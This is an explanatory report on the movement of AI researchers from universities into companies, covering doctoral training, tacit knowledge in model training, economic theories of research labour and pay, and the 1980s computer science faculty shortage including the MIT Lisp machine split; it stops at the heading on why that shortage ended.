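# Moving AI researchers from universities to companies: what companies gain and what it costs university research

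## How universities train AI researchers and how companies hire them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) get many of their researchers from universities. They hire new doctoral graduates and established professors, and occasionally a professor together with the professor's students. "Transfer" means any full or partial move from a university post or degree programme into company work. Critics call the loss of researchers to companies a "brain drain", a term also used for emigration between countries. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, reports that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Its figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), who linked publication records to census data on 42,000 researchers.

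The hiring has continued through 2026 and spread beyond computer science. In July Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, also counted three economics professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired since May. The worry is that companies are hiring the people who train their future hires, and how serious that is depends on what professors do for their students.

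### How a student becomes a researcher

A doctoral student is an apprentice in the research group of one professor, the supervisor. The student takes courses for a year or two while starting on a problem, which the supervisor has usually chosen because it can be finished. They meet most weeks to discuss the student's experiments, and the supervisor points out which results to distrust. The student writes a paper and rewrites it if reviewers reject it. Over time the student chooses more of the problems, and then collects the work in a dissertation.

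People usually say a PhD in computing takes four to six years. US government figures for 2024, in NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, give a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme. The median from the start of graduate school is 7.0 years, which includes master's degrees that some students earned elsewhere first. Few students pay for the doctorate themselves. Universities waived tuition for 85% of the 2024 graduates, and Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, puts the living stipend at about $40,000 a year. Some students earn the stipend by teaching. For 58% of the 2024 graduates in computing, the main support was a research assistantship or traineeship, typically paid from a grant that a professor won.

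One professor therefore matters to many cohorts. Suppose a professor takes three new students every two years and each stays for six. The group then has about nine people at a time, from beginners to those writing up, and the older ones teach the younger ones much of the craft. Over 25 years the professor trains nearly forty researchers. If the professor leaves, the current students must find another supervisor, and the students who would have come later never get that training. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an early version of a study of AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The study measured early funding for AI start-ups founded by graduates of those universities. Departures of tenured professors, who hold permanent posts, reduced this funding most when they came four to six years before the founder graduated, about when a doctoral student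 would have been starting. Start-up funding is a narrow measure of what anyone learned, but the timing fits the idea that students lose training when a professor leaves.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* of North American computing departments shows that the number of new doctoral students fell from 3,419 in 2024 to 2,982 in 2025. Because doctoral training takes years, this drop will not affect the number of new doctorates until around 2030 or later. Company hiring may not be the cause. AAU, an association of leading research universities, attributes a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major US universities to uncertainty over federal funding.

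Graduates who want a university career often take a temporary research post, a "postdoc", and then compete for a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent professorship. According to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 38% of the assistant professors whom departments hired in 2025 came from recent postdocs and 17% straight from a doctorate. Companies recruit from the same pool and, like universities, look at the papers that students write with their supervisors' help. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer science researchers from 2005 to 2020 and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia.

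### Tacit knowledge

Anyone can read a researcher's papers, so a company that hires the researcher must want something more. Part of what it wants is tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has fully written down and that people learn by working with someone who has it.

In the classic case, the sociologist Collins found in 1971 that seven British laboratories had built or were trying to build a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian laboratory had announced the design the year before, and journals had described it, but nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone from such a laboratory. One member of the Canadian group said that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

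Some of this was rivalry, but much of it was ignorance, because the inventors did not fully understand their own machine. One laboratory found the prescribed electrodes extremely hard to make, while another used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that much of the trouble came from the length of one wire. People working from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire, whereas people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

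Training a large AI model involves the same kind of skill. During a training run, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the "loss", a measure of its prediction error. The run converges if the loss falls and settles at a good level. The loss can also spike, climb, or settle too high, and papers about finished models rarely describe how researchers noticed these problems or what they did next.

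*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that builds open AI models, trained a fairly small model of 3 billion parameters on 384 specialised chips for nearly a month. Early on, the loss curve looked noisy. This reminded someone of "an old debugging war" from a few years before, so the team checked the new data-loading code and found that it read long documents straight through, which let one bad file fill a whole batch. Later the loss looked fine, but after about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on tests than a smaller one the team had trained earlier. The team suspected the code that split the model across chips, the one major component they had not tested separately, and found that it was giving each part the same random starting numbers. They corrected it and restarted the run.

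None of this was secret, and the team knew what to suspect because they had watched earlier runs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's staff needed similar judgment to train a model with 175 billion parameters. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and resumed from an earlier saved copy, using two internal readings to tell which copies were healthy enough. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) treats this as a distinct type of tacit knowledge, which covers decisions a reader can settle only by running the code and watching what happens.

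This explains only part of the hiring. Both teams learned these lessons inside companies, since few universities can afford the hardware and computing time for runs of this size. Doctoral students bring the same habit of diagnosis, learned on smaller runs. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit, as it did when both teams published the problems they had. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can work out experts' unstated know-how from the experts' decisions and help pass it to novices. If that carries over to training AI models, companies will have less reason to hire the people who have the know-how, though there is no sign of this yet in 2026 hiring.

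### Routes into companies

The routes differ mainly in what they leave behind.

| Route | What the researcher does | What the university keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate hiring | Takes a company job after the doctorate, or quits the doctorate for one | The supervisor |
| Internship | Works at a company for a few months as a student, then returns | The student |
| Full departure | Gives up a university post for a company job | A vacancy to fill |
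| Leave | Works for a company for a fixed time while the university holds the post open | The prospect of a return |
| Joint appointment | Holds a university post and a company post at the same time | Part of the researcher's time |
| Founding a start-up | Sets up a company, often around university research | Varies, since some founders keep their posts |
| Purchase of a start-up | Joins a larger company that buys the start-up for its staff | Usually no more than it kept when the start-up began |

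Graduate hiring almost certainly moves the most people. American universities awarded 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024 alone. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities in the fifteen years to 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of those, 149 took company jobs and 62 founded start-ups. Not every computing doctorate is in AI, and not every graduate joins a company, but the gap is very wide. Some students leave before they graduate. Sternlicht reports that a star doctoral student at the University of Chicago, with no professional experience, dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Companies also hire researchers by buying their start-ups. The best-known example is Google's 2013 purchase of a start-up from Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto laboratory,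 which brought over Hinton and two graduate students.

Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory often let established academics keep at least a part-time university post. The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagree about whether these joint appointments have become rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University thinks they have, because companies now offer millions for full-time commitment.

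Outsiders often cannot tell which route a professor has taken. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张, July 2026), which relays an investigation by the technology outlet The Information, lists several professors who joined AI laboratories that year. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta, and it was unclear whether Koyejo would continue to teach. A leave can also turn into a full departure, and Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, expects most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there.

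### Numbers, quality and time

A university's headcount shows the loss of researchers, but not a decline in the quality of its supervisors or the time they have for students. For example, a department might have forty professors, five of them in AI. Two of the five leave, and the department hires two new assistant professors. A third takes a joint appointment that leaves one day a week for the university. The department still has forty professors, but the two new ones have never supervised a student through a doctorate, and the third now has time for perhaps two students instead of eight.

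The number of assistant professors in the 89 departments that CRA tracked rose by 20% from 2020 to 2025, despite a fall in the last year. Departments attributed only 7.5% of their 2025 faculty losses to industry. These figures are good evidence that companies are not emptying computing departments. They don't show whether the people who left were the best supervisors, or how many hours the remaining faculty give to students. Faculty quality could even have risen, if the new hires are better than the people they replaced.

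A university can lose professors' time without its faculty headcount falling. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) reports that two professors at Stanford's business school, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be away this year. If they keep their posts, the school's headcount will not change, but they will not teach students that year.

### Open and proprietary research

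Open science is research that its authors publish for anyone to use, while proprietary research is work that its owner keeps secret or patents. The difference matters because open science produces spillovers, which are effects on people who took no part in the decision to do the research. For example, a published training method can help a rival company or a student in another country as much as it helps the inventor.

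Universities lean towards open work and companies towards proprietary work, but each does some of both. Universities patent inventions and license them. Meta released its smaller OPT models to everyone, offered researchers the largest on request, and published its logbook of training problems. Hugging Face began building large models partly because its staff feared that only a handful of companies would know how. Moving to a company therefore doesn't by itself make a researcher's work proprietary, but it does change who decides what to release. A university group needs no company's permission to release a model. Before Koyejo left for Meta, for example, a Stanford doctoral student under Koyejo's supervision had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

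### How researchers estimate the effect of a departure

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), a study of AI researchers' careers, ends with the question of whether things would be different if the researchers who moved to industry had stayed at universities. Because nobody can observe what would have happened, several studies rely on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

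Suppose, with invented numbers, that some departments lose an AI professor in 2015 and others lose nobody. In the departments that lose a professor, doctoral students publish an average of 4.0 papers each before 2015 and 4.4 after it. In the other departments, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.9 because the whole field is publishing more. The first group gains 0.4 papers per student and the second gains 0.9, so the estimated effect of the departure is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, or half a paper fewer per student. A before-and-after comparison of only the departments that lost a professor would miss this effect, because their average still rose. Comparing the two groups only after 2015 would also be misleading, because the departments that lost a professor were stronger to begin with and still lead by 4.4 to 3.9.

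The estimate assumes that without the departures both groups would have gained the same 0.9. Researchers test this by checking whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but the assumption can fail even if they did. If professors leave because a department is already declining, the estimate includes damage that would have happened anyway. If companies hire professors from departments that are improving, the estimate understates the harm. The choice of comparison group also matters. The study that the Becker Friedman Institute summarises measures how much pay researchers gain by moving to a company. It compares them with similar academics who changed jobs within academia, so that the ordinary effect of changing jobs is not counted as an effect of industry.

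### Three questions

Most of the careful data cover North America and end between 2018 and 2023. They don't include hiring in 2026, and students who started doctorates in 2023 will typically not finish until about 2029. This limited evidence bears on what companies gain by hiring from universities, what universities gain in return, and whether sustained hiring weakens the teaching and research that produced these researchers' skills.

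## Economic theory of why researchers move and who bears the cost

The usual economic case for public funding of university research is that a company can't stop others from using its basic discoveries, so it earns back only part of their value and does too little basic research. This spillover argument doesn't explain why universities should do the work, since a government could pay companies to do it. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, proposed an explanation based on who decides what a scientist works on. Their model also shows when a company will pay more than a university to have the same work done.

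### Freedom and direction

In the model, an idea must pass through a series of stages to become a product worth V, and it earns nothing if any stage fails. At each stage, a scientist can do practical work, which moves the idea to the next stage with probability p, or pursue another interest, which doesn't advance it. Scientists learn which they prefer only after studying the idea, and they prefer the practical work with probability α.

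A university lets its scientists choose, so the idea advances with probability α × p. A company tells them to do the practical work, so the idea advances with probability p. Scientists dislike losing the choice, and z is the extra pay that would make up for doing the work they like less. They face this only some of the time, so a company has to pay them (1 − α) × z more than a university does. Company research is the better choice when

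(1 − α) × p × (value of reaching the next stage) > (1 − α) × z

The left side is the value added by directing the research, and the right side is the pay premium. The (1 − α) cancels from both sides, leaving p × (value of reaching the next stage) > z.

Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.6. An idea then advances half the time in a company and 30% of the time in a university. If the pay premium is 1, company research is better once the next stage is worth more than 5, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1. The premium is 0.4z, not z, so a premium of 1 means that z is 2.5. If z were 1, the premium would be 0.4 and the threshold would be 2.

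The same numbers can illustrate a chain of three stages. A university scientist costs $100,000, a company scientist costs $200,000, and the finished product is worth $3 million. The calculation starts from the last stage because the value of each stage depends on the one after it. Amounts in the calculation are in units of $100,000.

| Stage | Value if the stage succeeds | Net value in a company | Net value in a university |
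|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 30 | 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 13 | 0.3 × 30 − 1 = 8 |
| Middle | 13 | 0.5 × 13 − 2 = 4.5 | 0.3 × 13 − 1 = 2.9 |
| First | 4.5 | 0.5 × 4.5 − 2 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 4.5 − 1 = 0.35 |

The university should do the first stage and a company the other two. Aghion and colleagues prove that a university should never take over a later stage from a company, because an idea gains value as it gets closer to market and the cost of scientists matters less. They also show that the switch to a company should come earlier if the final product is worth more or if scientists are less bothered by being told what to work on.

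Both changes are plausible in AI. Products built on neural networks have become very valuable, which makes companies willing to pay for work at earlier stages. The model doesn't include compute, but compute may well have reduced z, because a researcher who wants to train large models can often do so only at a company and may feel freer there than at a university. If so, the model's main reason for keeping early research in universities is much weaker.

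The size of the premium is also uncertain. Scott Stern compared the job offers of new biology PhDs who had more than one, and found a gap of roughly 20–30% of salary. Aghion and colleagues point out that this covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some scientists might not join a company at any salary. The gap for top AI researchers is far larger in the career records, and loss of freedom can't account for most of it.

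### Going private too early

In the table's first stage, the idea is worth more in a university (0.35) than in a company (0.25), but a company would still buy it because 0.25 is a profit. If the university's licensing office accepts any positive offer, the idea moves to a company one stage too soon and society loses $10,000. The early move raises the product's chance of reaching the market from 7.5% to 12.5%. The loss comes entirely from paying expensive scientists to do work that cheaper ones could have done.

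Early sale does more harm when the number of scientists can vary. Aghion and colleagues work through an eight-stage case in which the university should do the first three stages. If it sells the idea after the first, the chance of ever getting a product falls from 7.8% to 4.4%. The company that buys the idea hires about two scientists for the second stage, because they are expensive and the payoff is far away, and the stage succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 50% in a university. The example exaggerates the contrast by assuming that university scientists cost nothing, so the university can put any number of them on the problem.

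Selling an idea to a company early can also close off other lines of research. Suppose an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from market or a more basic one five stages away. The basic project might be more valuable at university wages but not worth doing at company wages, in which case a company that owns the idea will put everyone on the applied project. As evidence, Aghion and colleagues cite Kaplan, Sensoy and Stromberg, who followed 49 venture-backed companies from their first business plans until three years after they went public and found that only one changed its core business. Aghion and colleagues admit that this is not a sharp test, and sticking to a business plan is not the same as neglecting basic research.

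In practice, companies leave some research undirected. The paper's examples are 3M and Google, which gave some employees a day a week for their own research. In an extended version of the model, managers must make an effort to learn enough about a project to direct it, and they put in more effort as the payoff gets closer. Companies therefore become more directive, and pay researchers more, as research nears a product. This would fit some professors' impression that joint appointments have become rarer.

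The model has one large gap when applied to brain drain because it assumes an unlimited pool of potential scientists. Under that assumption, a company that hires a scientist never leaves a university short, and nobody has to train a replacement.

### Why companies hire people as well as reading papers

In the model, a company buys an idea and hires scientists to develop it. Companies also hire scientists so that they can use ideas from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the company's people already know. In one of the paper's examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, a team in which nobody has trained a language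 model may be unable to tell whether a new training method matters.

A company might pay for basic research that it then publishes because the work keeps its staff close enough to the field to act quickly when somebody else makes an advance. The same need explains why companies hire before they have a product. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may miss the signs that the field has become valuable, and by the time it notices, catching up costs more. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

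One test of the theory used research spending in about 1,700 business units and a survey of research managers published in the 1980s. If companies do research partly to learn, they should spend more where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Spending did rise with the importance of basic science to an industry, but not with the importance of applied science, which is easier to put to use. Computer science, though classed as an applied field, raised spending about as much as some of the basic sciences, perhaps because it was moving so fast. The test is indirect because it didn't measure how hard the knowledge was to learn, and the data are decades older than the AI boom.

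A company can't gain absorptive capacity just by hiring researchers, however. Cohen and Levinthal argue that much of it is specific to one company, and that new technical staff take a long time to become useful unless they join capable colleagues who know how the company works. A single star professor may therefore do little for a company with no AI group. This may be one reason companies hire several members of a laboratory together, as Google did with Hinton's. The need for capable colleagues would also lead companies with strong research groups to outbid the rest, because the same professor is worth more to them.

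### Why pay at the top can be enormous

A few AI researchers earn tens of millions of dollars a year, which absorptive capacity doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures of $50,000 for a postdoc, around $1 million for most researchers at leading AI companies, and over $30 million for a superstar. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that superstars need not be vastly better than their peers to earn vastly more. In a passage quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, he observed that performers of the first rank earn far more than those of the second, although "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences".

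This happens when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly worse people can't replace one better person. A popular singer's recording can reach everyone who wants it, and two mediocre songs don't make up for one good one. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so plumbers' pay varies much less.

AI research meets both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all its users at once. Companies also have too little compute to test every idea, so they need people who can pick the right experiments. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful results from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two. If the third result adds 1% to annual revenue of $10 billion, it is worth $100 million a year, and a rival bidding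 for the superstar can push their pay much of the way to that figure.

Researchers' pay can also rise for reasons other than skill. Companies that believe they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a great deal for a small improvement in their odds of winning, possibly more than the improvement is worth to society. Some researchers know the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run, which makes them more valuable to that rival. Nobody has a good measure of research ability, so it is hard to tell how much of the pay comes from each of these factors and how much from differences in skill.

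A university can't earn back a superstar's salary because a professor's teaching doesn't scale the way a company's product does. But a researcher who is paid a hundred times as much as their replacement isn't necessarily a hundred times better. If the superstar theory is right, the next-best candidate may be nearly as good, though this helps the university only if companies don't hire that candidate too.

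### Who pays for training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, explained why a company that needs researchers may not want to train them itself. Becker called training "general" if it is useful to many employers, as a hospital internship is. If a company pays for such training, rivals will offer the trained worker full market value, and the company gets nothing back whether it matches them or loses the worker. In a competitive labour market, then, companies provide general training only if the trainee pays for it, usually by accepting low wages. For example, if a trainee could produce $150,000 of work in a year and the training costs $60,000, including the value of work lost to training, the wage will be $90,000.

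A doctorate in AI is very general training, because a student who has learned to diagnose a failing experiment is useful to any AI company. As Becker described, students bear part of the cost of this training, since they give up a much larger salary to live on a stipend. But universities and taxpayers also bear a large share through tuition waivers and research grants. The return goes mainly to the graduate as salary, and some may go to the employer, but the university doesn't get a share when the graduate takes a job.

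The effect is stronger when a company hires the professor. The company bases its offer on what the professor's work is worth to it and ignores the students the professor would have trained. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those students would have been worth $1 million a year to the industry beyond their pay, spread evenly over ten companies. A company that hires the professor loses $100,000 a year and costs its rivals the other $900,000, a loss called the training spillover. If the professor's work brings the company $500,000 a year more than the salary, the company gains $400,000 a year while the industry as a whole loses $500,000. Holding back wouldn't help the company, since a rival would make the same offer.

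If students paid the full cost of their training, they could in principle pay professors enough to stay, and the market would take account of the loss to training when professors leave. But most students would find it hard to borrow that much against a future salary. Companies may also do more training than Becker expected. *Beyond Becker* (1999), a survey of later theories, explains that companies do pay for general training when labour markets are imperfect. For example, an employer may know how good its trainees are while its rivals can only guess. The rivals then bid less than the trainees are worth, and the employer keeps part of the return. AI companies do train people, including through internships, and their secrecy might make it harder for rivals to judge those trainees. But the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered to OpenAI researchers suggest that rivals have a fair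 idea of who is good.

### More money for the same scientists

Rising demand for researchers could solve the problem by itself if it quickly increased their number. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the fact that, if salaries are the only cost, spending on research equals the number of scientists times the average wage. If an industry spends 30% more on researchers and their number grows by only 5%, the average wage rises by about 24% and the industry gets only 5% more research time.

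Federal research spending in the United States rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, during a military buildup. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) estimated that this raised wages by 6.2% for physicists and 5% for aeronautical engineers, as reported by Romer. Because higher pay absorbed so much of the money, Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30–50% too high. Companies that got no government money also had to pay the higher wages, which reduced the research they could afford. In AI, the extra spending comes mainly from companies, and universities are among the employers that now have to pay more for the same people.

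The comparison with AI isn't exact. Salaries made up most of the research spending Goolsbee studied, whereas AI companies also spend heavily on chips, so a larger budget can buy more research even without more researchers. The wage effects Goolsbee found are also short-run.

Over a longer period, high pay should draw more students into the field. The economists Freeman and Salzman describe this as the normal way for a shortage to end, but the new supply takes years to arrive. In a model that Freeman published in 1971, high wages attract a large group of students, who all graduate years later and push wages down. Fewer students then enter, and the next shortage begins. Engineering was the standard example of this cycle.

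Romer was less confident that students respond at all. American universities awarded about as many undergraduate computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, although personal computers and the internet had arrived in between. One reason may be that students didn't know what graduates earned. When Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for this information, none replied with salary figures, while seven of ten business schools included them in the application packet. Today's students have almost certainly heard about AI salaries, so lack of information is probably a much smaller obstacle now.

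American universities awarded about 12,500 science and engineering doctorates in 1986 and about 19,000 in 1995. Foreign students accounted for most of the increase, because their numbers doubled while those of US citizens rose by about a quarter. Romer attributes the growth mainly to research grants, which pay for doctoral students, so the increase isn't good evidence that students were responding to wages.

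Universities also employed more recent doctorates without giving more of them faculty jobs. In the early 1980s they employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had earned doctorates within the previous three years, and roughly half held faculty jobs. By 1995 they employed 23,000, but the number with faculty jobs was still about 8,500. The additional people were postdocs or held other temporary posts.

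### A staffing example

A larger supply of researchers needs professors to train it, and companies are hiring from the same group. Some simple arithmetic shows when a faculty can replace itself. Let g be the number of doctorates per professor per year, and s the share of those graduates who enter the tenure track. Let q be the share of professors who leave for industry each year, and r the share who retire. Each year the faculty gains g × s and loses q + r, as fractions of its size, so it holds steady or grows when

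g × s ≥ q + r

The table shows what happens as companies hire more graduates (lower s) and more professors (higher q), assuming that g is 0.35 and r is 0.025. A g of 0.35 means about one doctorate per professor every three years. This is far below the output of a large AI group because the average includes professors who supervise few students or none.

| Case | s | q | Gain, g × s | Loss, q + r | Change per year |
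|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little company hiring | 0.26 | 0.022 | 9.1% | 4.7% | +4.4% |
| More professors leave | 0.26 | 0.034 | 9.1% | 5.9% | +3.2% |
| More graduates leave | 0.15 | 0.022 | 5.3% | 4.7% | +0.6% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.034 | 5.3% | 5.9% | −0.7% |

After ten years, a faculty of 100 would grow to about 154 in the top row and shrink to about 94 in the bottom one. The fall in s takes nearly four percentage points off annual growth and the rise in q takes off just over one, so new graduates' choices affect headcount more than the better-publicized departures of famous professors.

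These numbers are only illustrative, because s and q describe different groups of people. The share s concerns new graduates, some of whom take tenure-track jobs in departments that train no doctoral students. The exit rate q follows Akcigit and colleagues in counting anyone whose main job is at a university and who has published a paper, including postdocs and some doctoral students, who probably leave more often than professors do. It also includes moves to any employer outside higher education, not only AI companies. The exit rate for professors is therefore probably lower than 3.4%, and if it is below 2.75%, the faculty grows even when s is 0.15.

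Universities could also respond by admitting more students. In the bottom row, the faculty would hold steady if g rose from 0.35 to about 0.39, which means each professor would supervise roughly two and a quarter students at a time instead of two. But the extra students would take years to graduate, and only 15% of them would enter the tenure track. The formula also assumes that universities have a post for every graduate who wants one. If budgets limit the number of posts, more graduates will compete for the same jobs, s will fall as g rises, and the faculty won't grow. That is roughly what happened in American science between the early 1980s and 1995.

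Hiring from abroad works faster. In the bottom row, a department of forty professors would need only one extra foreign hire about every four years to stay the same size. American universities and companies have long relied on foreign researchers. In 1993, 39% of people with computer science doctorates in the United States had been born abroad. But a professor who moves from Toronto to California leaves a vacancy in Toronto, so foreign hiring can maintain one country's faculty without increasing the number of people worldwide who can train AI researchers.

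## The shortage of computer scientists in universities around 1980

Between about 1979 and 1982, American computer science departments had far more posts than candidates. The number of new doctorates had stopped growing, and most graduates were not going into teaching. By 1988 department heads were writing about the crisis as over. Because the shortage has ended, it is a useful check on today's worry about brain drain, although the people who lived through it disagree about what happened.

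### Reports of a crisis

The early warnings were about equipment. Experimental computer science means building a working system and measuring how it behaves, which takes more machines and technical staff than theory does. In 1979 a group of computer scientists sent a report called *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, better known as the Feldman report, to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in the United States. Peter Denning, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for the field, summarised the report's argument in *What is Experimental Computer Science?* (1980). According to his summary, the decline in experimental work had already slowed innovation, and much basic research in computing would stop unless universities revived experimental work on a large scale.

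The shortage became prominent in July 1980, when heads or representatives of 56 of the 83 North American departments that awarded computer science doctorates met at Snowbird, Utah. All of them endorsed a report on the crisis, which appeared the next year alongside Denning's letter *Eating Our Seed Corn*. Eric Roberts, who ran the computer science department at Wellesley College in those years, quotes the report's main figures in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?* Universities in the United States and Canada awarded 248 computer science doctorates in 1979. Fewer than 100 of the graduates chose academic careers, and they had more than 650 posts to choose from. American departments had 805 professors with doctorates in 1975 and 837 in 1979, a rise of 4%, while undergraduate demand was growing by 15–20% a year, or at least 75% over the same four years.

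The ratio of one candidate to seven posts makes the shortage look worse than it was for the leading departments. Denning's *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981) gives figures for 53 of them, which had an average of 3.6 posts to fill in 1979–80 and filled 2.5, or about 70%, still leaving a serious gap. Together they made about 130 hires, but fewer than 100 people with new doctorates took academic jobs anywhere, so they must also have hired people who weren't new graduates. Some of these were probably professors from other departments, whose moves would have shifted the shortage without reducing it. Most of the 650 posts were probably at colleges that didn't award doctorates, and these had the hardest time hiring.

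The title of Denning's letter refers to the grain that a farmer saves to plant the next year. Eating it provides more food that winter but leaves nothing to plant. Business Week had used the phrase in November 1980 to complain that companies were hiring both professors and the students who would have become professors. As evidence, Denning reported that for every 100 new doctorates who took academic posts, the number of professors with doctorates had grown by only about three, because nearly all the new arrivals were replacing people who had left.

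Kent Curtis, in *Computer Manpower* (1982), reported an NSF survey in which pay ranked third among the reasons faculty left universities, behind poor research opportunities and what Curtis called "institutional disincentives", which included uncertain tenure, heavy teaching loads and difficulty getting money to attend conferences. The equipment problem made this worse. Experimental systems take a long time to yield papers, and universities had difficulty judging such work when deciding on promotions. As a result, many young researchers thought industry was a better place to do it. People may play down money when asked why they quit, and Curtis also noted that some had doubled their salaries by changing jobs. Still, universities could do something about most of the complaints.

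In an NSF survey of engineering schools, 80% were handling the surge in students by increasing teaching loads and 66% by using more teaching assistants or part-time staff, and 35% reported that professors had fewer chances to do research. These changes made professors' jobs less attractive, and doctoral students could see that. Curtis thought that market forces would fix the shortage everywhere except in education. Companies that couldn't find computer scientists could retrain physicists on the job, and many did, but universities would accept only people with doctorates, which took years to earn. Curtis doubted that supply and demand for permanent academic staff could balance in less than a generation.

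The next Snowbird meeting, in 1982, found little improvement. Universities were still awarding about 250 doctorates a year, while demand was about five times that, and they had more unfilled posts than in 1980.

### The MIT AI Laboratory

Few records from the period describe how departures affected the people left behind. The exception concerns a bitter dispute in AI. In the 1970s, programmers at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the Lisp machine, a personal computer for running very large programs in Lisp, the language that most AI researchers there used. Companies wanted to buy it, but around 1980 the group split over how to sell it. Richard Greenblatt, who had invented the machine, started Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI), which was meant to grow slowly with little outside investment. Most of the others joined Symbolics, which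 raised millions of dollars.

Richard Stallman, a programmer, joined neither company. In *The Road to GNU* (1983), he accused Symbolics of hiring "everyone at MIT not welded down" and so killing the laboratory. Greenblatt had wanted people to work part time at both LMI and MIT to limit the harm to the laboratory. Symbolics complained of a conflict of interest, and the LMI people had to leave too. The professors and students who remained didn't know how to maintain the machines. The main computer broke in February 1982, and nobody repaired it.

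Stallman also explains why the group didn't grow back. Programmers had always left from time to time, and those who stayed had trained new ones. Now nobody was left to teach newcomers, and people expected Symbolics to hire anyone they did train, so training hardly seemed worthwhile. This is Becker's argument about general training, made here by a member of the group that lost its programmers.

The companies also stopped sharing software. Stallman (2002), in *My Lisp Experiences and the Development of GNU Emacs*, blamed a badly written contract that required both companies to let MIT use their improvements but gave MIT no right to add them to the shared version. Symbolics began to enforce this restriction in 1982. This account fits an email from the time, quoted in *Gems from really old lisp mailing lists*, announcing that MIT could use the company's software but not distribute it outside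 the laboratory. Stallman spent about two years rewriting Symbolics' improvements so that LMI could have them too, then left to start GNU, a free operating system.

Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, called much of this "pure hogwash" in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*. He says that Symbolics hired only four full-time people and one part-timer from the laboratory. LMI had signed the same licence and also kept its changes private. Weinreb argues that exactly the same people would have left if there had been only one company. David Moon, another Symbolics founder, backed this version in a 2007 comment reproduced in *On the Origin of Emacs in 1976*. The number hired is still in dispute. Phillips (1999), in the MIT thesis *If it works, it's not AI*, put it at 14.

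Both men had a stake in the story, but their accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Weinreb counts only the people who went to Symbolics and leaves out those who went to LMI, including Greenblatt. The list of founders also includes two people from MIT's other computing laboratory and one from its plasma physics laboratory. If the group was small, five people could have been most of it, but neither account gives its size. Weinreb's best point is that the same people would have left anyway. That answers the charge that Symbolics acted out of malice, but the market for Lisp machines could still have emptied the group.

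It is harder to tell how much research suffered, because Stallman was describing the loss of a community and of the staff who kept the computers running. The professors and students stayed, so a count of faculty would have shown no change, but the laboratory lost tacit knowledge about its own machines. MIT later replaced some of that knowledge by buying computers from Symbolics.

### Why the shortage ended

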